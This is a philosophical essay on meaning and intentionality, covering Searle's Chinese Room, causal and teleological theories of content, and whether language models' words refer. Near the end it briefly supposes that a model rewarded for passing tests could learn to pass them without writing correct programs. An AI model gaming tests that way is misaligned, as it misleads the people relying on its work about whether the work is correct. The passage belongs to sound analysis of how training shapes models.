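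Requiring information to be true excludes some useful statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "There will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false statement is more useful. Floridi allows for this by distinguishing informativeness from information, so the false statement can be informative without being information. Other philosophers measure how close a statement is to the truth, and let false statements carry information.

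SelfAwarePatterns's claim that data always has meaning differs from Floridi's definition on meaningfulness as well as truth. Suppose a cat walks across a keyboard and types "fjjjk". Floridi wouldn't count this as semantic information, because on his view it isn't meaningful. SelfAwarePatterns thinks it does have a meaning, presumably something to do with the cat's paws. He defends calling such patterns information by arguing that they can always become semantic once someone understands where they came from. He also counts a false weather report as information, since it has causes and effects like any other report.

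### If everything means something

Others have proposed similarly wide notions. Díaz Nafría and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Emergence and Evolution of Meaning* that information is always meaningful, in a sense that extends one of Floridi's definitions. Smits's *Geometry of information* treats meaning as a kind of fit that comes in degrees. Its examples include a key that fits a lock and a mountain slope that channels water. In contrast, Language Log's *Data vs. information* holds that data become information only when a sentient observer brings a context to them.

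A wide notion of meaning has advantages. It lets us say that a tree ring was evidence of a drought before there were any scientists, which seems true. It also means we don't have to suppose that meaning suddenly appeared at some point in the history of life, because the causal relations that brains and languages use were already there. And it encourages people to ask where an odd pattern came from before dismissing it as noise.

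If every pattern has meaning, the word "meaningless" is useless. The Voynich manuscript is a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, and scholars disagree about whether it contains a text or elaborate gibberish. On this view it is meaningful either way, since we could learn something about the writer even from gibberish. The scholars' question is still a good one, so we would need another word for what they are asking about.

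The wide notion also leaves out error. A badly cut key doesn't fit its lock, but it doesn't misrepresent the lock, and Smits's degrees of fit don't change that. Someone can draw the wrong conclusion from the scatter of gravel on a drive, but the scatter isn't false. If the Voynich manuscript does contain a text, however, some of its sentences may be false.

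## Does the account answer Searle's Chinese Room?

Someone could copy out the whole Voynich manuscript and learn which characters tend to follow which without finding out whether any of it means anything. The philosopher John Searle thought that computers are always in this position with language, however well they appear to use it. His paper *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responded to Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program like Schank's could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story, because the program had a stored outline of what people do in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

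### The man with the rule book

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. When people outside pass in more symbols, he follows the rules and passes symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols they pass in are questions about a story, or that the ones he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. If the people outside then give him a story and questions in English, he answers equally well, but this time he understands the story and the questions.

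In 1984 he turned this into a short argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out in four steps:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their shapes.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself is not content, and is not sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not minds, and are not sufficient for them.

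The room supports the claim that form isn't sufficient for content, since the man has all of the form and none of the content.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which symbol stands for hamburgers. SelfAwarePatterns' *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (2019) defends the systems reply. The blogger suggests that anyone who could hold so much in his head might also have a second thinker there. He also points out that damage to Wernicke's area, a region of the brain, would destroy his ability to understand English. He understands English even though the rest of his brain doesn't understand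 it by itself.

The philosopher David Cole supports a similar view by considering the room's answers. If someone asks in Chinese what the speaker had for breakfast, the reply won't describe Searle's breakfast, so if anyone understands the question, it is someone other than Searle. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't settle whether anyone understands the question, but the argument doesn't show that anyone does. Searle complained that supporters of the systems reply simply assumed it.

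The blogger's main complaint is that nobody could do what Searle describes. He estimates that a brain goes through at least hundreds of billions of events to take in and answer a question. A man who carried out one instruction a second would need about 3,200 years for each hundred billion. A commenter replied that we can imagine Searle working at a computer's speed. The blogger answered that Searle's argument relies on intuition, and that his own intuition changes when he pictures a process that takes centuries. This gives a reason to distrust the feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but no evidence that anything in the room does understand it.

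### What a program leaves out

The causal-informational account gives a different reason for thinking that form isn't sufficient for content. Suppose a program adds one to a number whenever it receives a pulse. The number is about visitors to a museum if the pulses come from a turnstile, but about rain if they come from a rain gauge that sends one each time a small bucket fills and tips. The program is the same in both places, so it can't be what makes "40" about visitors and not rain. A causal theorist can therefore accept Searle's argument, because its conclusion is only about programs by themselves.

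The disagreement is about computers. A program that isn't running does nothing, but a computer running one is a physical process with causes and effects outside itself. David Chalmers makes this point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are formal, form isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The parody's argument fails because following a recipe involves flour and an oven as well as instructions.

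Searle partly anticipated this. He accepted that a running program has the power to produce its own next step, but said that any other causal powers belong to the particular machine. We could always run the same program on a machine without them, he argued. That is true of the counter, which we can unplug from the turnstile. But it shows only that content depends on something besides the program, and a computer may have that too.

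Searle thought the room lacked understanding because it lacked the brain's causal powers. He held that brains produce intentionality through their biology, much as the body produces milk, though he left open whether Martians with a different chemistry might do it as well. He also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. A causal theorist can agree, since a simulated storm has none of a real storm's effects outside the computer. A simulated brain with no connection to the world would likewise lack the causes and effects that give a real brain's states their content. But a robot whose states depend on real hamburgers and guide a real arm does have causes and effects of this kind.

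It is also hard to say which causal powers Searle had in mind. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to their inputs exactly as the cells did. You would go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, at some stage you would presumably stop meaning anything by what you said. On most causal theories your words would keep their meanings, because the chips would preserve the words' connections with the world. Searle called it an empirical question which other materials could have the brain's causal powers, but no experiment on your behaviour could detect the loss of meaning.

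### Original and derived intentionality

Searle distinguishes original intentionality, which a thing has by itself, from derived intentionality, which it has because someone interprets it. A belief that it is raining has the original kind, while the sentence "It is raining" has content only because people use and understand it. He thinks computers have at most the derived kind, which comes from the people who program and use them.

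The museum's counter partly supports Searle. Its number would depend on visitors even if nobody ever looked at it. But, like the smoke alarm, it can be wrong only because its designers gave it a function.

SelfAwarePatterns replied in 2019 that the firing of a neuron, like a computer's state, means nothing by itself. He wrote that the firing gets its meaning from evolution and its relation to the environment, just as a computer's states get theirs from its designers and its environment. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks neurons have meaning built in, but it leaves out the difference between designers and natural selection. If selection gives a brain state its function, no other mind supplied that function, so the state's content isn't derived.

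According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because it is people who add, using the machines. Still, his theory seems to allow an artificial system to acquire genuine content if it learns in the right way. A critic may object that engineers would still choose which results to reward. But in Dretske's example, a psychologist chose which of a rat's presses to reward, and nobody concludes that the rat's brain state is about the light only because the psychologist thinks so. However, the rat needed the food, and it isn't clear that a machine needs its rewards in a comparable way.

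Daniel Dennett rejects Searle's distinction and holds that all intentionality is derived. He treats talk of beliefs as a way to predict behaviour, which can work for machines as well as for people. A causal theorist doesn't have to go that far. Suppose a robot announces "I am now in the clock-room", and a listener thinks the words are about another robot. The listener is wrong, because the speaking robot's location produced the announcement. His interpretation is a guess about what the words mean, so it can't give them their meaning. Searle could still reply that the words have a meaning only because English speakers gave them one.

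### Could a wall run a word processor?

In the 1990s Searle argued that computation is relative to an observer. He claimed that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the steps of WordStar, an early word processor. Someone who chose the right labels could then describe the wall as running WordStar. Whether a brain runs a program would likewise depend on how somebody describes the brain, and the program couldn't explain why the brain has thoughts.

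Suppose we label a wall's state at noon "2 + 3" and its state a second later "5". Under these labels, the wall has added two numbers correctly. But a working calculator would also have shown 6 if someone had entered 2 + 4, and the labels give us no reason to think the wall would have done the same. Chalmers and Ned Block both reply to Searle that running a program requires more than one matching sequence of states, because the machine must also be such that other inputs would have led to the right outputs. What the machine would do under such interventions doesn't depend on an observer.

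Searle is right about a smaller point, which is that what a circuit computes depends on how we label its voltages. An electronic gate whose output is at a high voltage only when both its inputs are computes "and" if we call a high voltage "1", but "or" if we call a low voltage "1". Nothing in the gate favours either choice. But if a shop has two doors, and each input is high only when its own door is locked, then the output is high only when both doors are locked, whichever voltage we call "1". A causal theory of content needs only this dependence of the output on the doors.

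### Giving the computer a camera

Supporters of the robot reply propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this proposal with causal theories of reference. Searle noticed that its supporters already concede that there is more to thinking than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this. To him the camera's input is only more symbols. He still understands nothing, and in his view neither does the robot.

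On the causal account, though, it doesn't matter what the man knows. Suppose that a symbol reaches him whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera and that, by following his rules, he then sends out the symbols that make the arm pick it up. The symbol depends on hamburgers whether or not he is aware of it. Searle has shown that the man doesn't know what the symbol means, but the symbol can still mean something, just as the signals in an optic nerve are about things even though the nerve's cells don't know what those things are.

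In his 1980 reply, Fodor agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs, but thought that a computer could have them if it had the right causal connections with the world. He said that a connection that passes through a little man in the robot's head isn't the right kind, and that it is a fallacy to conclude from this that no connection is. Fodor is right about the fallacy, but it is less clear why passing through the man makes a connection the wrong kind. If the man follows his rules reliably, hamburgers still cause the robot's symbol for them, and the symbol still causes its arm to move. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, and his later theory of asymmetric dependence doesn't obviously rule out connections that pass through the man.

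By 1991 Fodor had changed his argument and held that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person in between. On this view, the man in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had met. A causal theorist would do better to treat the man as a slow and unusual component, and to say that the robot's symbols can have contents he doesn't know about.

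Even so, having a symbol that tracks hamburgers is much less than understanding the word "hamburger". Someone who understands the word also knows that people eat hamburgers, and why a customer might send back a burnt one. Tim Crane suggests that if the man himself memorised the rules and then went to live among Chinese speakers, he would probably soon work out what the symbols mean.

### What would ground a symbol?

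SelfAwarePatterns returned to the subject in *The barrier of meaning* (20 November 2019), arguing that the neural networks of the time had only a thin and brittle understanding because they lacked a full model of the world. Changing a few pixels in a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, could make a network misidentify what was in it. He thought people understand complex ideas as metaphors for things they know physically, and that understanding an idea usually means being able to trace the metaphor back to them.

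Some of his evidence is out of date. He described a test in which a council refuses demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the reader has to work out who feared it. He wrote that no AI could do this, but language models now can. He had already wondered, though, whether a system might pass such tests without deep comprehension.

One commenter observed that a dictionary defines every word using other words, so a reader could go from definition to definition without ever learning what the words refer to. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990, using the example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. He thinks that symbols need grounding in a system's ability to sense and act on things, a view close to the robot reply. But he also defends Searle against the systems reply, and argued in 2012 that even a robot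 with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

William Rapaport takes the opposite view in the *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* (2017). He has argued since the 1980s that manipulating symbols in a suitable way is enough for understanding a language. He uses "syntax" broadly, for the properties of any set of things and the relations among them. Semantics normally relates two sets, such as words and what they stand for. But if a system contains both words and concepts, the links between them are relations within a single system, so they count as syntax too.

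Rapaport illustrates pure syntax with arbitrary marks and rules. You can follow the rules for one mark, F₂, without knowing what it means. But the same rules give "and" its role in thought, so it is hard to insist that F₂ means nothing. Rapaport's view is persuasive for words like "and".

Rapaport's argument is less persuasive for "hamburger". A system might link its concept of a hamburger to its concepts of bread and restaurants, but as with the counter, those internal links could stay the same even if the concept were about something else. Rapaport could extend the system to include the camera and the hamburger, since he thinks the world also has a syntax. But then "syntax" covers the connections that Searle said a program leaves out, and he and Searle disagree mainly about what the word means.

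Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, would rather ask how good a particular symbol is than how symbols are possible. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* proposes that an internal variable is a symbol for something in a given set of environments if knowing the variable lets you predict that thing well there. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a thermostat has beliefs. Armstrong thinks the thermostat's real flaw is that its internal variable tracks temperature poorly across environments.

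Suppose a room is hot half the time and cold half the time. In a laboratory, the thermostat's reading is always right, so it carries one bit about the temperature. In a house, sunlight falls on the sensor a fifth of the time, regardless of the room's temperature, and the reading is then always "hot". The reading in the house carries only about 0.61 bits about the room's temperature, but about 0.97 bits, all the information it has, about the current in the wire from the sensor. By Armstrong's test, it has become a better symbol for the current than for the temperature. A person who wanted to know the temperature would move the sensor into the shade, so her estimate would stay close to the temperature even when the thermostat went wrong. Kumar calls this kind of correction reference maintenance.

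Armstrong's test doesn't answer Searle, who would have denied beliefs even to a perfectly accurate thermostat. He pointed out that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and thought it absurd to describe a piece of metal on the wall in those terms. The test also relies on prediction alone, so by that test each of the referee's scoreboards would be a symbol for the other.

### Does meaning need someone who already understands?

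Searle's argument about information applies directly to the causal-informational account. He argued that if processing information involves knowing what it is about, as it does when someone reads a story, computers don't process information. If it doesn't involve this knowledge, computers do process information, but so do stomachs and hurricanes, and the inputs and outputs are information about something only if an observer treats them that way.

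SelfAwarePatterns is vulnerable to this argument because he holds that information is semantic only for a receiver who knows enough about its causes and possible effects. The tree ring of 1580 is semantic information for the researcher because she knows how trees grow. But her knowledge is itself a pattern, presumably an arrangement of connections in her brain. For that pattern to be semantic, some receiver must know how it came about and what it can do. She can't be that receiver, because she knows nothing about her own synapses. If the receiver is another part of her brain, its knowledge is a further pattern that needs its own receiver, so the explanation always relies on somebody or something that already understands.

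The blogger can answer this objection quickly, because he also thinks that patterns have meaning whether or not anyone can use that meaning. A person's brain states can therefore have meaning without a further reader. But so can the states of her stomach, and Searle would say that such a theory can't explain what distinguishes a mind from a stomach.

A better reply is that the receiver can be a process that doesn't know anything. A commenter under the 2021 post proposed that representation takes two processes, one to create a pattern and one to interpret it, and that the second determines the pattern's semantic information. The blogger broadly agreed, and noted that a pattern could then have several interpretations. Bees interpret a dance in this sense by flying to a certain place, without knowing how dances work. Dennett has similarly argued that we can divide a clever interpreter into a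 team of less clever ones, and divide those again, until each job is simple enough for a machine. The researcher's knowledge would then consist of connections, shaped by learning, that lead her from the sight of a narrow ring to a conclusion about rain. No further reader has to understand those connections for her to reach that conclusion.

This stops the regress only if something distinguishes a process that interprets from one that merely reacts. Function can draw this distinction, as it can in Demski's account of meaning as optimisation, though it doesn't rule out every process in the stomach. Some cells in the stomach's lining detect partly digested protein and release a hormone that makes other cells secrete acid. On Millikan's theory, the hormone could well be a signal about food. That is easier to accept if we separate content from understanding. The signal may be about food, and may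 even be false, although nothing in the stomach understands digestion.

### The feeling of understanding

When Searle reads English, he has the experience of understanding it, and an account of the words' causes and effects seems to leave that experience out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he appears to hold that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. Terence Horgan agrees that genuine intentionality requires conscious experience, and thinks this is the real lesson of the Chinese Room. If they are right, a robot's states could have all the right causes and effects and still not be about anything.

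One difficulty for this view is that a person's experience might not match their use of language. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but your conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question and gave the right answer anyway. It seems at least as natural to say that you understood it and had a strange experience. People teach one another language by responding to what learners say and do, since they can't observe anyone's experience. Similarly, if some of our ancestors had talked and acted just like the others but without any experience, natural selection would not have favored either group.

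Searle can reply that our ancestors' experiences were features of their brains and helped cause their behavior. The argument also shows only that a difference between a conscious speaker and an unconscious one would be hard to detect, and such a difference might exist even if nobody could detect it. A causal theory of content doesn't explain why any process should feel like something. Most of its defenders would say it doesn't have to, because a state can be about something without being conscious.

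SelfAwarePatterns is closer to Searle than his post on the Chinese Room suggests. In the comments on his later post, he wrote that language always comes down to conscious experience or action. He argued that nobody can explain "purple" to a person born blind, and that an AI would need to have such experiences itself to understand the words for them. Another commenter disagreed, and described someone who met his baby twins, a boy and a girl, and asked whether they were identical. The person had presumably seen plenty of boys and girls, so the mistake came from a gap in their concepts, not a lack of experience. SelfAwarePatterns accepted that an AI's concepts might rest on a different base from ours and still overlap with ours enough to be useful.

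He doesn't think experience is beyond the reach of a causal account. He finds it increasingly plausible that consciousness, at least in humans, is a system's awareness of its own awareness, which a computer might have. Searle also thinks physical causes produce experience, but he denies that running a program could ever be enough.

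## Do the words a language model writes mean anything?

Searle's man follows rules that somebody wrote for him, but nobody writes such rules for a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It learns to use words by learning to continue text from a vast amount of human writing. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 poll agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial way. Having content requires less than understanding, so a model's words might mean something even if the model could not understand language in this sense.

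### The history of one word

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it outputs "Paris". The causes of that output begin with the city. Many people who lived in Paris, visited it or governed France from it wrote about it, as did others who only repeated what they had read. Developers collected a great deal of this writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In training, it gives a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the token that does come next more probable. After enough passages, a question about the French capital makes "Paris" very probable.

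A reader may plan a holiday because of a word the model writes. If the model operates a booking program, the program may convert the word into a station code and then issue a ticket.

The output does depend on the city. If Lyon had been the capital for the past three centuries, people would have written different things, and the model would now output "Lyon". But if the government moved to Lyon tomorrow, the same model would keep producing "Paris" until someone retrained it or gave it newer text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes the middle of the causal chain from the city to the output. When people refer to things, they leave patterns in how words go together, and training can turn these patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model.

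By SelfAwarePatterns' formula, this is enough to give the output meaning, but the formula also gives meaning to whatever a cat types by walking across a keyboard. Paris, Texas, has also left traces in the text. A more useful theory has to identify which of these causes the word "Paris" is about and explain what would make the word wrong.

### An octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, that is, from just the text. They defined meaning as the relation between the text and what a speaker intends to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell Bender and Koller's thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English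 taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it doesn't know that "coconut" stands for anything.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose instead that the castaways might never notice the change. However good the replies are, they still seem meaningless to many people.

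But some of the octopus's replies are better connected with the world than others. Suppose it rains half the time on the second island, and the first castaway asks whether it is raining there now. Before the octopus cut the cable, an honest answer carried one bit of information about the rain, but the octopus's answer carries none if nothing about the weather reaches it. If she asks whether coconuts float, though, the answer depends on what the castaways used to say about coconuts, which depended on coconuts. So cutting the cable removed the replies' connection with present events but not with past ones.

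Even the worthless answer may be about rain, just as a sentence about rain in 2090 can be. The octopus's signals might also have got their meaning on other occasions.

### Joining the chain

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether a name refers to anything when a model produces it. Their question is narrower than Bender and Koller's, whose main claim was about what a system can learn. Imagine that some ants at a picnic happen to leave marks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The marks in the sand aren't false, because they aren't about anyone.

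Luke's only source is one mistaken sentence in an article. If a name stood for whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, his "Peano" would stand for Gödel, and what he wrote would be true. Saul Kripke used similar cases to argue that a name gets its reference from its history. In his simplified picture, someone first attaches the name to a person or thing, in what Kripke called a baptism. Others learn the name from that person and pass it on. When Luke uses "Peano", he refers to the person given that name at the start of the chain that reaches him, whatever he believes about that person.

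Real chains are less tidy because a name can come to refer to something else. "Paris" comes from the Parisii, a people who lived in the area before the Romans built a town there, so at some point the name moved from the people to the place. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also uses the city as an example and explains that you can't find out what "Paris" is about by examining only the person who says "John is in Paris".

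Other speakers can also help fix what a word refers to. In Hilary Putnam's example, someone who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. She is wrong, because she uses "beech" for whatever the experts call beeches.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a model. If its training text includes the sentence Luke read, the model has received a string with the same history. Form alone can't determine what a word refers to, but this text is more than form, since each "Peano" in it came from somebody in the chain. Luke has had no contact with Peano either, so lack of contact alone can't stop the model's word from referring.

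A better objection is that the model never joins the chain. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. A man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when he calls the aardvark, although the emperor is among the causes of what he says. It is doubtful whether a model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention can't be very demanding, because small children use names without thinking about reference or communities of speakers. They leave open whether a model could have even this minimal intention.

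A causal theorist might not need the intention. It serves to distinguish people who continue a practice from people who start a new one, and training may do the same for a model. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model's use of "Napoleon" departs from the use in the text, so the model uses the name as it does because other people use it that way. If training can supply functions, it gives the model the function of conforming to their use.

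Perhaps the model's words can mean something without the model joining the chain. A photocopied page can be about Paris although the copier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that the same is true of a simple program that reproduces long passages word for word. If a program instead picks single words at random, according to how often each occurs, the words keep their meanings. But Lederman and Mahowald doubt that a sentence produced by luck means anything, any more than a sand dune that wind has blown into the shape of a sentence does.

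A language model's sentences are often new, but it isn't luck that they make sense. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald think the model's words refer because its output depends causally on whether its training text was intelligible. If people had written gibberish, the model would produce gibberish too.

New names are harder to explain as copies. A model that writes software might create a file, name it, and use the name later. No chain of human use connects the name to that file, so if the name refers to it, something the model did must have made the connection. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

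Mandelkern and Linzen finish with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that he can refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is a person, presumably with wishes and feelings about his situation, and these may be part of why we take his words seriously.

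### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus example assumes that reference determines meaning. They defend a version of conceptual role semantics, in which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and they hold that a model can learn many of these relations from text. In presenting their argument, *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark. Piantadosi and Hill also hold that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to determine whether it has meanings, because its design, its training data and what it was trained to do can't settle the question.

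There is some evidence that text conveys a good deal of the world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, a few colour words with the numerical codes screens use for them. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for other colour words. It also learned to use direction words in small grids made of text characters, and could still do so when the researchers rotated the grids.

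But the structure of a text doesn't determine what its words refer to. In a perfect mirror image of our world, most people would write with the hand that we would call the left, and call it the "right" hand. They would write the same words in the same order as we do, so a model trained on their text could end up with the same weights as ours. Yet "right" would refer to opposite sides in the two worlds. The difference lies in what the writers were talking about, which is a cause of the text, and studying the words alone would not reveal it.

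So conceptual role may be the whole meaning of "and" and much of the meaning of "prime number", but it leaves out part of the meaning of "right" and "Paris".

### What does training select for?

Coelho Mollo and Millière adapted the name "vector grounding problem" from Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" because language models compute with vectors. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word with sights and movements, relational grounding with other words, and epistemic grounding with a store of facts. In communicative grounding, speakers make sure they are talking about the same thing. These four connect representations with other representations. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it is about, so they think a model needs this kind.

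Like Dretske and Shea, they require a state to carry information about the thing it represents and to have a history that gave it the function of doing so. A model can meet the information requirement indirectly, as another link in a chain of testimony. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

The requirement about history is harder to meet, because the initial training rewards the prediction of text. Suppose that 70% of the passages naming Australia's capital correctly give Canberra, 30% wrongly give Sydney, and nothing else distinguishes them. If a model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the rest, its average error, on the measure that training usually minimises, is

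−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

The error is lowest when q is 0.7, at about 0.88 bits. A model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.99 would have an error of about 2 bits, so training would push it away from the truth and towards the proportions in the text.

In Fodor's pond, every dark spot was a fly, so nothing in the frogs' history could settle which of the two their states had the function of tracking. Training on text helps with this problem because text sometimes misdescribes the world, and when it does, the training favors matching the text. That is a good reason to think it gives a model's states the function of tracking what people write.

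A defender can reply that some text is hard to predict without keeping track of its subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a model that learns only from records of moves in a board game. If it develops a state that tracks the board because this helps it predict legal moves, the state may have the function of representing the board. This is plausible for games, where every recorded move can be legal, but less so for capital cities, because people make mistakes about them.

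Their main argument concerns a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chatbot developers often ask people to rank a model's answers, with instructions to prefer those that are truthful, helpful and harmless. They use the rankings to train a second model to predict people's preferences, and then adjust the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements. A false answer then fails by a standard that comes from the model's own training history, whether or not anyone reads it.

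Most of the states involved already existed before this stage, but that needn't matter. Penguins inherited their wings from flying birds, and selection has since kept and reshaped them for swimming, so the wings are now for swimming. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that states which help a model give true answers persist through the later training because of the information they carry.

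The difficulty is that human raters give the rewards, and they reward what they believe. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, the training will favour "Sydney". We could then say that the function of the model's states is to track what raters approve of. A child who learns "bird" from her parents also depends on people who are sometimes wrong, and nobody thinks she means "whatever my parents call a bird". But she can later look at birds for herself.

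The argument is stronger if the raters look things up, because they are then correcting the model to keep it in line with the world, which is close to what Kumar calls reference maintenance. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the right kind to ask for, but considers the problem unsolved despite such arguments.

In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a model differs from an industrial controller, since people adjust both until they are satisfied with the results. If meaning depends on function, the difference may be smaller than it looks, because a controller's reading can also be wrong. But engineers decide in advance what a controller's reading should stand for, and nobody decides this for each of a model's internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière think these states may have contents that don't match any human concept,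 because training shaped them under different pressures from ours.

### Cameras, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière think adding pictures isn't enough to connect a model with the world. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. Its training rewards matching an image with its caption, whether or not the caption is true. If the captions regularly called wolves dogs, CLIP would learn to do the same, just as the text about Australia could teach a model to answer "Sydney". So matching photographs of dogs with the word "dog" may not amount to tracking dogs, though it looks like it.

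They also imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and every movement they make, from birth. A model could learn from millions of these recordings to predict what a person will perceive and do over the next few seconds. It would have a much richer record of the world than text provides, but it would still only be predicting recordings.

A robot body doesn't automatically help either. In SayCan, a language model turned an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into a series of steps for a robot, but the robot's success or failure did not affect the language model's training. In a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, however, an agent in a virtual world looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "dax". It then had to follow instructions like "pick up a dax", and training rewarded it for succeeding. Its state for "dax"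 came to guide its movements because the state correlated with daxes, much as the rat's brain state came to control bar pressing because it correlated with the light.

By 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière thought the most interesting systems were ones whose training connects perception, action and success. They mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, the robot's own bodily states and sequences of actions. Some internal states survive this training because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. The connection with success matters because a robot that only copied recorded movements would raise the same doubts as the sensorigraph.

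Results can also provide a standard for a model without a body. Suppose training rewards a model for writing programs that pass certain tests. A computer runs the tests, so the reward doesn't depend on whether a rater believes the program works. But somebody chose the tests, and the model might learn to write programs that pass them and do nothing else correctly. Training would then have selected the model's states for passing tests, which isn't quite the same as writing correct programs.

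Tools immediately change what causes a model's output. Without them, a model asked for today's temperature in Paris is in the octopus's position, because its answer can reflect only past writing and whatever the question reveals. If the model consults a weather service, its answer depends on a thermometer in the city, and warming the thermometer would change the answer. Whether any of the model's states has the function of carrying this information still depends on the model's training.

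It also becomes harder to say what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the model, another component, or the whole system of model, memory and tools. Suppose a user wants to go to France, the model outputs "Paris", and a booking program books a ticket to Paris, Texas. The ticket is clearly a mistake, but it might be the whole system's mistake even if each component did what it was designed to do.

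### Does the model need a body or feelings?

Harnad himself doesn't think training on text and feedback is enough. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a conversation with DeepSeek's chatbot, Harnad (2025) still holds that understanding has to start with sensing and acting. A robot that can sense and act can then learn more words from descriptions, as long as it already understands the words in them. For example, someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from a dictionary. Harnad calls language models "ungrounded tools (like dictionaries) for the grounded user".

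The words in a dictionary refer to things, so a model's words might too, even if this comparison is right. The comparison implies that the model doesn't understand them. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking words to sensory representations only raises the question of what connects those representations to the world. But Harnad requires a robot that deals with the things themselves, and such a robot would probably meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions too.

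The disagreement is about whether anything less would be enough. Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, but he already knew many words for things he had seen and handled. A model has no such words to start from unless its later training provides them. The story of Izzy is meant to show that such words aren't necessary, but it simply assumes that someone in his position could learn a language.

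Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, is sceptical for a different reason. Following Grice, he explains a speaker's meaning in terms of her intentions. He argues that intentions serve goals, and that goals ultimately come from feelings, which natural selection gave us. On his view, a symbol means something to an organism only if the organism can attach feelings to it. He concludes that the language models of the time didn't mean what people took their answers to mean. But he thinks rewards could simulate feelings, at least if we set aside what it is like to have them, so his objection doesn't apply to every possible machine.

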